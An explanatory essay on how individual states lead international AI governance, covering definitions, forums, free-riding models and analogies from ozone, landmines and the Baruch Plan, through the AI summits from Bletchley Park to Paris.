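# National champions of international AI governance and the risks of leadership by single states

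## What a national champion is, and where AI rules are made between states

In international AI governance, a national champion is a state, or a national institution such as a government testing body, that leads in getting other states to adopt shared rules and norms or to set up or join shared bodies for AI. International AI governance means the rules, norms, standards and bodies through which states jointly steer how people develop and use AI. A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not a law backs it. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because companies in very few countries build these models and people nearly everywhere use them.

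There is no world legislature to write AI rules, so a shared rule usually starts when a government pushes for it. People who favour national champions think somebody has to move first. Sceptics worry about rival sets of rules, the contest between the United States and China, and the advantages a government can write into a rule it drafts.

### Three tests

A national champion of international AI governance is a state that spends money or diplomatic effort, or accepts burdens on its own companies, to seek a shared rule or body that other states are free to join or refuse. Many states have influence over AI without doing this.

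The Netherlands is an example of a national champion. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how Dutch officials prepared and negotiated a joint commitment on military AI before delegations arrived in The Hague for the first summit on the subject in 2023. South Korea hosted the second summit in 2024, and the two governments then brought a resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly. In September 2026 the Dutch government published a call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, backed by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Norway's prime minister heads the list of signatories, so the Netherlands does not deserve all the credit. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and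 nobody had the power to make them.

Cost is the hardest of these to judge. A summit takes money and officials' time, but a law that burdens a country's own industry costs far more and gives other governments better evidence that the country is committed.

The freedom to refuse matters because leadership needs followers who choose to follow. *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (Fang and Zhang, 2025) bases its whole account on this point and illustrates it with two runners. Usain Bolt dominated sprinting for a decade, but his competitors never regarded him as their leader. Sebastian Coe won Olympic gold twice at 1500 metres, but he became a leader later, as president of World Athletics, where he pushed through reforms that other people had to live with. Fang and Zhang also argue that buying or copying a country's products is not the same as following it. Toyota's engineers, for example,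 studied Ford's assembly line closely in order to beat the Americans.

### What falls outside the definition

The older meaning of "national champion" comes from industrial policy, where it is a firm that its government favours with contracts, subsidies or protection. Such a corporate national champion is easy to confuse with a state that champions AI governance, because one government can promote both its firm and a common rule at the same meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when France hosted the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026, it invited the Paris developer Mistral AI to join them, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. A host acts as a national champion when it uses such a meeting to ask other leaders to accept a common rule, whereas using it to win business for a home company is industrial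 policy.

A dominant power that imposes its terms is not a national champion either. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that American export controls on advanced chips show that Washington can constrain who gets the computing power needed for frontier systems. But a country that cannot buy the chips has not agreed to any rules. Leadership and coercion are hard to separate in practice, because large states attach rewards and penalties to most of what they propose. One workable test is whether a country that refuses a proposal ends up worse off than if it had never been made. If so, the country faces a threat, and its signature is poor evidence of leadership. The American campaign against the Chinese firm Huawei's 5G equipment is a borderline case. Britain, Australia and Canada all restricted or banned the equipment. They had their own security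 concerns, but they also had an alliance with the United States to maintain.

Hosting a summit does not by itself make a state a champion. Switzerland will hold the next AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). It will become a champion if Swiss diplomats use their role as chair to get states to agree on a text or an institution.

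The last case is a country that excels but does not care whether others follow. *Environmental leaders and pioneers* (Wurzel and Liefferink, 2017) sorts states by their ambition for policy at home and for influence abroad. A pioneer has only the first, a symbolic leader has ambition abroad but does little at home, a pusher has both, and a laggard has neither. A national champion needs ambition abroad, so a pioneer does not qualify, however much others learn from its example. The scheme does not include technical skill, so a country could train the best models in the world and still be a laggard.

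### Hard cases

Although the European Union is not a nation, it makes sense to treat it as a state here because it legislates like one. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding law in every member state. The Act imposes obligations on European companies, but EU lawmakers have deferred the rules on high-risk systems by 16 months. Governments outside the EU remain free to legislate differently.

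Fang and Zhang would still object that few countries outside the EU truly follow its model, and that the EU cannot count as a leader without followers. The first claim is disputable, since the Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025) describes South Africa's national AI policy framework as EU-like. The second makes success part of the definition, so a failed champion becomes a contradiction in terms and there is no way to ask why some champions attract followers and others do not. It seems better to define a champion by what it attempts and to count its followers afterwards.

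AI safety institutes, whatever their current names, are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Much of their work is domestic. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, and such agreements require nothing of other countries. But some institutes also spend staff time on methods that they want their foreign counterparts to use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this through an international network, which in July 2026 completed its first guidance on how to choose benchmarks, compare results between evaluations and bring out a model's full capabilities, as described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An institute that does this can be a national champion of a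 limited kind, able to persuade other testers but not to commit its own government to a treaty.

A state may promote global rules that mainly serve to sell its own technology. China's Digital Silk Road, launched in 2015, covers more than 130 projects and offers developing countries financing, data centres, networks and technology transfer, with Chinese-led standards built into the systems. Fang and Zhang count this as leadership that has attracted followers, which fits poorly with their own principle that a purchase is not a vote for the seller's vision. A better test of whether a country has joined a shared standard or only bought a product is whether it could keep the standard while using another supplier's equipment.

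The same check counts against the United States. Pax Silica, the American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. When AI governance specialists discussed it the following month, several asked what it had to offer without a public framework or roadmap. Tanner and colleagues record that many signatories wanted reassurance about continued access to American frontier models. A state that signs to keep that access is acting more like a customer than a follower. Neither initiative is purely a sales drive, since both governments also spend money and talk about common principles, but counts of projects and signatures overstate how much either government leads.

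### Four ways to lead

The terms usually used to describe how states lead come from the political scientist Oran Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), a study of how international institutions form. Young distinguished three types of leadership among individual negotiators, and later writers extended them to states. Students of domestic politics also recognise a charismatic type, but Young saw no evidence that force of personality plays a significant role in bargaining over international institutions.

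Structural leadership means using material power, such as market access, money or technology, to change what others gain from agreeing. Pax Silica is an AI example. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million under it, starting with a shipment-tracking pilot at Panama's ports.

Entrepreneurial leadership means convening, setting agendas and brokering deals. South Korea provided it at the OECD, a group of mostly rich market democracies, whose 2019 recommendation on AI became one of the first sets of AI principles that governments agreed on. A South Korean chaired both the expert group and the committee that prepared it, and steered the debates towards a text the United States could accept, according to an official whom Natorski interviewed.

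Intellectual leadership means supplying the ideas and evidence that others use to understand the problem. The British government publishes the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. The specialists who met in July 2026 thought different forums were converging on a similar list of risks, partly because of this report and a newer one from the UN.

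Wurzel and Liefferink add leadership by example, which means adopting a rule or institution at home first so that others can copy it. One example is Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which GIGA calls an influential blueprint for other countries in Southeast Asia.

Young thought that much of the work depends on how the different types of leadership interact, and the OECD case supports this. The chair brokered an agreement by fitting the text to the one state without which the agreement would have failed.

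### Where states meet

A handful of forums do most of the work between states. They overlap, and none has authority over the others.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Governments the host invites, plus companies and researchers | Produce non-binding declarations; held at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and in India, with Geneva next | Natorski; GIGA; Swissinfo |
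| G7 | Seven large, rich democracies, with the EU | Agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, the Hiroshima AI Process | Natorski |
| OECD | 38 members; 47 adherents to its AI recommendation by 2024 | Maintains shared AI principles and a voluntary reporting scheme for companies | Natorski; GIGA |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 members from all five UN regions | Reviews the evidence each year and makes no policy recommendations | Tanner and colleagues |
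| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Discusses AI governance; first met in Geneva in July 2026, with New York to follow in May 2027 | Tanner and colleagues |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Develops common methods for testing AI models | AISI |

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its new name drops the word "safety", as do the new names of the British and American institutes.

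China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and it has no institute in the testing network. Of the venues listed here, American and Chinese officials therefore meet only at the summits and the UN. China has also started setting up its own cooperation organisation. In September 2026 the United States and China began a direct dialogue on AI, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cover in *AISN #82*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

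### Who builds frontier AI, and who can bind the builders

At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, have the strongest public models. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they lead among models that anyone can download. The UN panel's first report put the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

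The forums have many members, while the industry is based mainly in two countries, which largely explains why binding AI law is still mostly national. Chesterman observes that international AI norms are overwhelmingly non-binding, and that most binding regulation comes from individual states or, most notably, the EU. The forums produce soft law, meaning commitments such as declarations and voluntary codes that no court can enforce. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, but the convention binds only the states that ratify it.

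Governments have largely wanted to keep control of international AI rules. Natorski finds that in several agreements, companies, academics and campaigners joined the early consultations before diplomats took over. In the Council of Europe talks, the American delegation asked to exclude observers from the sensitive rounds because it did not want states' positions made public. The G7 agreed that each jurisdiction could apply the Hiroshima code in its own way. Southeast Asian governments similarly specified that national law takes precedence over their 2024 guide on AI ethics.

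Enforcement also depends on states, because only a government can fine a company, close a market to it or stop a shipment of chips. For most frontier developers, the American government is best placed to do so. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Since the US government is unwilling to impose such a duty at home, it is unlikely to accept one by treaty. The UN has tried to reach the companies more directly, but with little force. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states committed themselves to keeping their own digital laws in line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect it.

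Soft law may still be a sensible place to start. Human rights norms began with commitments that many countries could accept because they demanded little, and became more binding over the following decades. Chesterman accepts this precedent but doubts that AI allows that much time. Governments can make and undo national law more quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

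## Why cooperation may need one state to go first

A government that wants a common AI rule can adopt it at home and hope that others follow. The usual argument for doing so is that AI safety is partly a public good, that states supply too little of such goods when each decides for itself, that a leader can fix this by taking on the initial burden or getting the others to act together, and that AI changes too quickly to wait until every state agrees. Each premise is true of some AI risks and false of others, and the one about what a leader can fix needs the most revision.

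### What kind of good AI safety is

A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that no supplier can withhold from those who did not pay. A stable climate is the standard example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the results of safety work fit this definition better than the resources that go into it. If developers stop releasing models that help people build weapons, everyone is safer, including people in countries that did nothing. Knowledge from safety research also spreads once somebody publishes it. But the computing power, money and skilled researchers needed to produce that knowledge are scarce, and those who have them can keep them from others.

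Governments may also have a reason to keep the knowledge secret. Research into a model's inner workings can make the model both easier to supervise and more capable, so a state that fears a rival may not want to share the research. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox. They think countries can more easily separate monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident-handling procedures from work that makes models more capable.

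The premise that cooperation may need one state to go first holds for harms that cross borders, a narrower subject than "AI safety" suggests. Much AI regulation does not involve global public goods. If a city's welfare office uses a biased model to pick out fraud suspects, the city's residents suffer, and their own government can stop it without waiting for another country to lead.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that most of the risks may come from a handful of countries. If safety is treated as a shared good and everybody's job, the governments and companies with the most power over those risks can more easily excuse inaction by saying they are waiting for the others.

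### Ten states and a costly rule

Suppose ten states are considering a rule that makes AI developers test their models before release. Joining costs a state 6 units in inspectors' salaries and delayed sales. Each state that joins makes all ten safer, which is worth 2 units to each.

| States that join | Net gain of each joiner | Net gain of each state outside | What one joiner would get by leaving |
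|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 14 | none outside | 18 |

A state that joins produces 20 units of safety at a cost of 6, so the ten states together do best if everyone joins. But the joiner keeps only 2 of the 20. If it leaves, it saves 6 and loses 2, so it is 4 better off however many others have joined, as long as they stay. All ten states reason this way, so none joins and each gets zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and taking the benefit without contributing is called free-riding.

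If one state values its own contribution at 7 instead of 2, perhaps because it is home to most of the developers and an accident would hit it first, it gains 1 by joining alone. It therefore joins, and the other nine get 2 each without contributing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think the great powers might be such members in AI, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and protect others as a side effect.

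The other nine, however, have no more reason to join than before, because each would still give up 6 and gain 2. A leader that wants them to join has to change those payoffs.

A leading state can pay others to join. A reluctant state needs 4 to cover its loss, so a leader that gains 7 whenever any state joins comes out 3 ahead each time it pays. It can also threaten states that stay out with a trade penalty of more than 4. Or it can propose a treaty that takes effect only when all ten states have ratified it. Each state then chooses between gaining 14 and gaining nothing, so none can benefit from the others' cooperation without joining. The treaty is the cheapest option and requires more diplomacy than money, but it gives every state a veto, and states are again tempted to cheat once it is in force.

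A state that goes first can also change what others believe about the cost of testing. If its developers discover that testing costs 1 instead of 6, the other nine states will learn this and join out of self-interest. If the cost does turn out to be 6, the leader's experience will only confirm what the others feared.

### When one careless state is enough

With one assumption changed, every state gets 20 if all ten join and nothing if even one stays out. A state that leads alone loses 6 and makes nobody safer, so even the state that valued its contribution at 7 has no reason to start.

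Cheating also loses its appeal once all ten states have joined, because a state that leaves saves 6 but loses 20. States hold back because they doubt one another, so a leader's job is to reassure them, perhaps by admitting inspectors first. The leader may also have to pay for a state that cannot afford to join, and the other nine have good reason to contribute.

Economists call a public good "aggregate-effort" when it depends on everyone's combined contributions, "weakest-link" when it depends on the smallest contribution, and "best-shot" when a single success serves everyone, as a new vaccine design can. Blomquist and colleagues apply all three categories to AI.

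Testing methods are close to being a "best-shot" public good, one that the most successful single effort can supply for everyone. A country that works out how to detect a dangerous capability and publishes the method makes it available to other countries, but cannot make anyone use it.

AI-assisted fraud looks more like an aggregate-effort problem. Each large market that requires developers to add safeguards reduces the harm, whatever other markets do. Some of that reduction is lost if developers move to countries with lighter rules.

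The weakest-link case applies best to a model that would let a novice make a biological weapon. If one developer publishes such a model for download, safeguards in other countries do little good. Only states with developers able to build the model count as links, and at the frontier these are the United States and China. But the best downloadable models are only some months behind the frontier, so the number of people who can misuse a given capability grows quickly. A careful leader gives the rest of the world time to prepare. This time is worth more than the zero benefit in the example, but much less than safety.

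Accidents fall in between. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance of losing control of a system, with the same terrible result. The chance that at least one loses control is 34%. If the country that hosts three of them eliminates their risk, the chance falls to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why "it only takes one" is a poor excuse for inaction by the state with most of the developers.

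### Does the leader have to be dominant?

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the classic argument for a single leader in his work on the Depression of the 1930s. He thought the slump went so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. Somebody had to keep markets open and lend in a crisis, and he argued that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". According to *Hegemonic stability theory*, he reasoned that small and medium-sized countries are all tempted to free-ride, and that only a dominant power has both the means and the motive to supply stability by itself.

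Robert Keohane, a political scientist, replied that cooperation can outlast the dominant power that set it up. States deal with each other year after year, and international institutions help them see which of them keep their promises. Suppose one defection ends the arrangement for good in the ten-state example. A state that leaves gets 18 once, and a state that stays gets 14 every year. It should stay if it values next year's gains at more than about 22% of this year's. In a group of only four, where staying brings 2 a year and leaving brings 6 once, the threshold rises to 67%.

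AI is a hard case for Keohane's mechanism. Governments cannot easily tell whether a foreign developer skipped a test. And if a government expects the first country with a vastly better system to stay ahead permanently, it has little reason to care about future gains from cooperation.

Snidal (1985) raised a different objection in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. He separated a benevolent version of the theory, in which the strong state supplies the good for others, from a coercive one, in which it makes them contribute. Both versions assume that states cannot act collectively, which Snidal thought was probably wrong. He used simple models to show that a dominant power's decline can leave states better off, with the gains shared more fairly.

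A small group of states can cooperate without a leader because each member knows the group needs it. In the table, four joiners gain 2 each. If one leaves, the remaining three only break even and may as well give up, which would leave the deserter with nothing, so it stays. A group of five doesn't hold together in this way, because a deserter can count on the other four to carry on. But each of the four gains much less than the 14 it would have gained if all ten states had joined.

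Keohane's reply is about sustaining cooperation, but there is not yet much binding cooperation on frontier AI to sustain. A recent model of world trade bears on the harder problem of starting it. In *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025) find that moving from a power-based system to a rules-based one requires a dominant country. Later leaders without such dominance may uphold the rules because they expect to lose the lead one day. The rules survive only if they are not too costly to set up, countries are patient, and leadership changes hands often.

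The result concerns trade rather than AI, so it is suggestive at best. It does point to an argument that might persuade an American government, which is that rules made while American companies are ahead would still bind Chinese companies if they took the lead. A version of Snidal's small group large enough to govern frontier AI would need the United States and probably China, the two states least likely to accept each other as leader.

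### Is AI too fast for universal agreement?

Treaties can be slow. States signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992 but did not agree on limits to emissions until the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which came into force in 2005. Leading AI developers now release new models every few months.

But a small group of states can also move quickly, so slowness at the UN does not prove that one state should go alone. Another option is the proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. States would quickly adopt a convention that sets out shared objectives and a decision-making process, then add specific protocols on the most urgent problems.

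A framework convention speeds up agreement only once the important states want to agree. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little of its members, but the United States wanted limits, and a protocol with real ones followed two years later. The climate convention had the same design, but the United States resisted limits and emissions kept rising.

The speed of AI development is also a disadvantage for the first mover. A government that regulates early acts when it knows least, and it may have to revise its rule before any other government has copied it. The European Union has already postponed its own rules for high-risk AI. I would not rely heavily on the argument from speed. It supports acting before everyone agrees, but it doesn't show who should act or whether others will follow.

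### Whether a third of states is enough

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink have a more hopeful account of why other states follow. They describe norms as developing in three stages. In the first, people with strong views about proper conduct, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, win over a few governments. After the battle of Solferino in 1859, for example, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant helped to found the Red Cross and persuaded governments to treat medics and the wounded as neutral.

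In the second stage, called a cascade, governments adopt the norm rapidly, often without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to look legitimate, fit in, and think well of themselves. In the third stage, people stop arguing about the norm, as with women's suffrage, which hardly any government now debates.

A tipping point separates the first stage from the second. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that norms rarely reach it before a third of the world's states have adopted them. American campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those that then existed, to adopt it. Another 48 or so followed within twenty years. The first states to adopt a norm need not be powerful, since New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage a decade or two before Britain and the United States.

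In the ten-state example, a cascade adds a penalty for staying out. Suppose that once enough states have joined, the embarrassment of being outside is equivalent to a loss of 5. A state that leaves then loses 7 and saves 6, so free-riding makes it worse off. This is how a state that leads by example, without offering money, might eventually get others to cooperate.

The estimate of a third comes from only a few norms, and Finnemore and Sikkink had no theory of why norms tip there or how to predict when one will. They also argued that a norm tips only if its early adopters include critical states, meaning those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose.

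For frontier AI, that condition matters much more than the fraction. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 65 states, roughly three times as many as backed the Dutch call for mandatory testing. A country that adopted women's suffrage gave its own women the vote, whatever its neighbours did. But if 65 countries without a frontier developer adopt a rule on how to train frontier models, no developer has to change anything unless those countries make compliance a condition of selling to them. Counting states makes more sense for things every government does itself, such as using AI in its courts or armed forces.

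The ozone treaty used a better count, requiring ratification by eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the gases. If an AI treaty applied the same rule to computing power, the United States could meet the two-thirds requirement alone, since it has about 75% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures. Without the United States, the treaty could not take effect even if China and every other country ratified it.

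### Ozone: the leader with the most to gain

The best evidence for the argument that one state should go first is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared the costs and benefits for Americans through 2075. If the United States alone kept to the protocol's limits, the agency expected benefits of $1,373 billion at a cost of $21 billion. If other countries took part, it expected benefits of $3,575 billion at the same cost.

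So the United States was like the state in the example that gains by joining alone, with benefits 65 times its costs. Most of the benefit came from avoided deaths from skin cancer, which EPA valued at $3 million each, and it discounted future benefits by only 2% a year. These assumptions are open to dispute, but even when EPA raised the discount rate to 6%, the avoided deaths alone were worth about twelve times the cost of the protocol.

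In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) argues that ozone did not present a prisoner's dilemma. The United States still needed the Montreal Protocol. American officials expected half the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, and 1.2% with the agreement. If the United States acted alone, they expected a loss of 49%, because growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals elsewhere would cancel out its effort. Acting alone would have given Americans little more than several decades of lower risk.

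The early history of CFC regulation suggests that one state's good example is not always enough to make others follow. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its aerosol production fell by nearly 95%. The European Community refused to take similar measures, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. The British government was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. American enthusiasm then faded, and in 1982 members of the American delegation indicated that they would not have banned the spray cans if they had known what they had since learned.

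In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986, when it was making progress on substitutes and had reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules. American negotiators asked for cuts of 95%, the Europeans offered a freeze, and they settled on 50% in the Montreal Protocol. The protocol also included trade sanctions, gave developing countries ten extra years, and led to a fund to help them pay. The United States had gone first in 1978, but others followed only after scientific evidence, pressure and financial help had changed what they stood to gain.

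In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, and it has an even larger share of frontier AI. A serious American rule on frontier AI would therefore cover much of the problem immediately.

The differences between CFCs and frontier AI are less encouraging. Chemical companies could sell a substitute for CFCs, officials could measure how much was produced, and no government expected giving them up to weaken it in war. No government has an estimate of the costs and benefits of regulating frontier AI that is nearly as authoritative as the EPA's figures for CFCs, and the Trump administration's refusal to require licences suggests that it does not expect to gain by acting alone. Sunstein's other case, the Kyoto Protocol, may be a closer match, and it shows that a state that leads on one problem can obstruct action on another. The United States had led on CFCs,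 but it rejected Kyoto because politicians in both parties thought that the costs to Americans would exceed the benefits.

### Landmines: leading without the great powers

Canada and Norway lacked such influence when they took up the campaign against anti-personnel landmines. Governments had been discussing mines in UN forums that worked by consensus, so any determined state could delay the others. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a complete ban. Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo. American negotiators asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and the other delegations refused.

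By May 1997 about 60 states supported the landmine ban, close to a third of the world's total. Britain and France, which had both produced mines, came to support it in the middle of that year. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela carried moral weight, particularly in Africa. In December more than 120 states signed the treaty.

The landmine ban is an excellent illustration of Finnemore and Sikkink's argument. It also shows that a middle power can lead by convening other states, provided it is willing to leave out those that will not agree. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban still did some good because landmines are an aggregate-effort problem. Each army that gives them up leaves fewer in the ground, whatever other armies do.

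Many AI rules could work the same way. Governments can agree on how their own soldiers or police use AI, and the agreement will have some effect even if the largest powers don't join. The Dutch and South Korean work on military AI takes this approach. The approach is much less promising for rules on building frontier models, because the countries likely to stay out are the ones where the developers are based.

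A treaty that leaves out the great powers can lose members later. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, moved to leave the landmine treaty. They had accepted the ban when they felt safe, and changed their minds when Russia, which had never joined, became more threatening. States that give up a military use of AI while a hostile neighbour keeps it would feel the same pressure.

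### The Baruch Plan: an offer to go first, later

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to plants making bomb-grade material, and inspect the rest. Under the plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

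The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons before discussing control. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. More than twenty years after Baruch's speech, states settled for the more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty.

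This was a weakest-link problem, since one hidden bomb programme could undo the whole arrangement. Countries in that position need reassurance, and the plan offered the Soviet government very little. The Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and give up their veto while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States led the drafting of the rule but asked its rival to take the first risk. Stalin might have rejected a more generous offer too, so the failure does not prove that a better sequence would have worked.

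An American proposal for international control of frontier AI could easily meet the same suspicion. A country that is behind will wonder whether the rules are meant to keep it behind, and a country that is ahead will not want to slow down before it can check on its rival. Checking may be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a bomb programme needs uranium and specialised plants, while the data centres that train a dangerous model also do ordinary commercial work, and private companies own most of them.

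The gap between the United States and China in AI is much smaller than the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons in 1946. The Soviet Union had no bomb then, and accepting the Baruch Plan meant giving up the chance to build one. China already has AI developers within months of the frontier, so it could accept limits without giving up the technology, and the United States has more reason to want limits on its rival than it had in 1946.

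## Leading by convening: summits and joint declarations

A government that cannot pay other states to adopt a rule or punish them for refusing can still bring them together to negotiate. Young called this entrepreneurial leadership. Canada used it on landmines, and most attempts to lead on AI have taken the same form. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and smaller groups of leaders issued two more declarations in the autumn of 2026. No court can enforce the resulting texts, so their value depends on what the signatories did afterwards.

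### What a host decides

The host of a summit chooses its theme, which affects whom governments send and what they discuss. If the theme is preventing a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, governments send security officials and safety researchers, and testing seems the natural answer. They send industry ministers to a summit on how AI can help poor countries grow, and the discussion is about investment and access. Guests can object to the theme, but the host has usually announced it before inviting them.

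A summit host can get stronger wording in a declaration by inviting fewer governments, since each one may object to a sentence, but the declaration then looks less legitimate and the governments left out can ignore it. Hosts often respond by holding several sessions and asking each group to sign a different text.

The host's officials also usually write the first draft, as the Dutch did for the 2023 summit on military AI. This gives the host influence over the wording, because a sentence in the draft stays unless somebody objects, while a delegation that wants to add one has to persuade everyone else. But if the host insists on unanimity, the government that cares least about reaching a deal has the most say, because it is the most willing to walk away. The host can avoid this by publishing a finished text and asking others to endorse it unchanged, though fewer may sign.

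Last, the host decides what happens after the meeting. A deadline, a named group of people or a date for the next meeting gives signatories a reason to act. But the AI summits move from country to country, and each new host can choose a different question and let the previous host's promises lapse.

Guests also have power over the host. A prime minister who has invited the world's press needs a success before the summit ends, so a large state can ask for a lot in return for its signature.

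### Bletchley Park, 2023: getting China to sign

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His officials limited the agenda to frontier AI and concentrated on deliberate misuse and loss of control. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and other groups complained in an open letter that the agenda neglected people already affected by AI at work and elsewhere.

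Sunak's most disputed decision was to invite China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, urged him to withdraw the invitation. He replied that a serious strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

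China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration mattered because China develops frontier AI, and preventing the worst frontier risks is close to a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful country. The G7 had just agreed its code of conduct for AI developers without China. After Bletchley, neither Washington nor Beijing could easily dismiss catastrophic risk as the other's propaganda.

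To reach agreement, the governments accepted weak wording. They promised to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and keep talking, but they set no limits on models and no deadlines for companies.

Sunak got a stronger agreement from a smaller meeting on the second day. Ten governments, the EU and leading AI companies agreed that governments should be able to test new models before and after release. China was not part of this agreement. The agreement took time to have any effect. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only large developer to have allowed anything close to testing before release. By the end of that year, British and American government testers had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

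Two other results of the summit outlasted the publicity. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit. The participating governments also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### Seoul, 2024: companies make promises

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. They kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration at the leaders' video session. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China took part in the talks but did not sign, although it had joined the other great powers in signing the Bletchley declaration about six months earlier.

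The ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model would meaningfully help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

The hosts got more from the companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese firm, Zhipu. Four more joined later, two of them Chinese. Each company promised to

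- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it could be reduced;
- refrain from developing or releasing a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework explaining all this before the summit in France.

These promises were more specific than anything governments had asked of themselves. But they left the most important choice to the companies, since each set its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them, with no inspector to check. The last promise did have a deadline, and anyone online could see which companies had kept it.

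### Paris, 2025: two refusals

President Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The title no longer included the word "safety", and the French organisers widened the agenda to cover jobs, open-source software, energy use and AI in the public interest. Macron also announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI there, an announcement that counts as industrial policy under the definition used earlier.

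About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, the third declaration in a series that Britain had started fifteen months earlier. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to attack excessive regulation and warned other governments against imposing tighter rules on American technology companies. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, though many observers suspected that London mainly wanted to stay on good terms with Washington.

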